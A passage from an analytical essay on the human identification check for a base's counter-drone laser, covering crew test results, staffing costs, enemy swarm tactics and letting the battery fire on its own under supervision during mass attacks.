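The crews missed 12 of the 20 aircraft with people on board, so a redesign is needed whatever the required average. They may have taken a missing transponder signal as proof of hostility, as a Patriot crew might have done with the British Tornado in 2003. The designers could require the officer to call the tower before approving a shot at any object of that size. The trainers would then need new false tracks, since the crews may remember the old ones.

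*Known Good, Known Bad* also suggests comparing crews who have been told to look for errors with crews who have not. If the warned crews catch many more false tracks, crews have the evidence to spot them but don't always use it, so designers should work on attention and workload. If the warning makes no difference, crews probably lack the evidence, and reminding them to be careful won't help.

The real catch rate could easily be lower than 75%, because one track in five was false in the exercises and vigilance tends to fade when false tracks are rarer. The range is also too narrow if the tracks were not separate trials, for example if one tired crew accounted for most of the misses. The trainers should therefore use several crews and report each one's results. The figure applies only to this airfield and this version of the software.

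### The cost, and an enemy without such limits

The check requires time and staff. During the 30 seconds it takes, a typical drone flies 750 metres closer, which leaves less time for a second shot if the interceptor misses. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If two officers take turns so that neither watches for more than half an hour at a time, the battery needs nine people for this task, not counting cover for leave and training.

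The weapon also has benefits that a slow check could reduce. Military officials say the border laser downed 11 drones in less than two weeks, while drone activity there fell by 75% (CBS News, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*). In October 2026 the Pentagon chose four directed-energy weapons, the class that includes lasers, for its counter-drone programme at US bases (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*).

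The most serious objection is that an enemy may accept no such limits. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an enemy may exploit a force's moral standards, for example by hiding weapons in hospitals. Here, an attacker could send drones down the approach path, where the launcher can't fire, or send 20 at once. One officer could check only three of them in 90 seconds, so the other 17 would get through.

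War on the Rocks replies that armed forces must match their opponents' capabilities, but that restraint also holds alliances together and sustains public support for a war. This may be true over a long campaign, but it doesn't help a base with 17 drones approaching. A more practical reply is that a force that makes mistakes can lose the freedom to use its weapon, as happened with Patriot in 2003. The early use of the laser also led to a two-month dispute with the FAA.

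The designers can also prepare for a mass attack. If the tower has closed the runway and confirmed that the sky is clear, the commander could let the battery fire by itself at small, low-flying objects for ten minutes, while the identification officer watches and can stop it. This changes the officer's role from in the loop to on the loop, so the crew needs a separate test for it. Clearing the sky takes time, and an enemy could keep the airport closed with false alarms. If the drones arrive before the last airliner has landed, the commander has to weigh the danger to the base against the danger to the passengers. The orders should already specify how much risk to each is acceptable.
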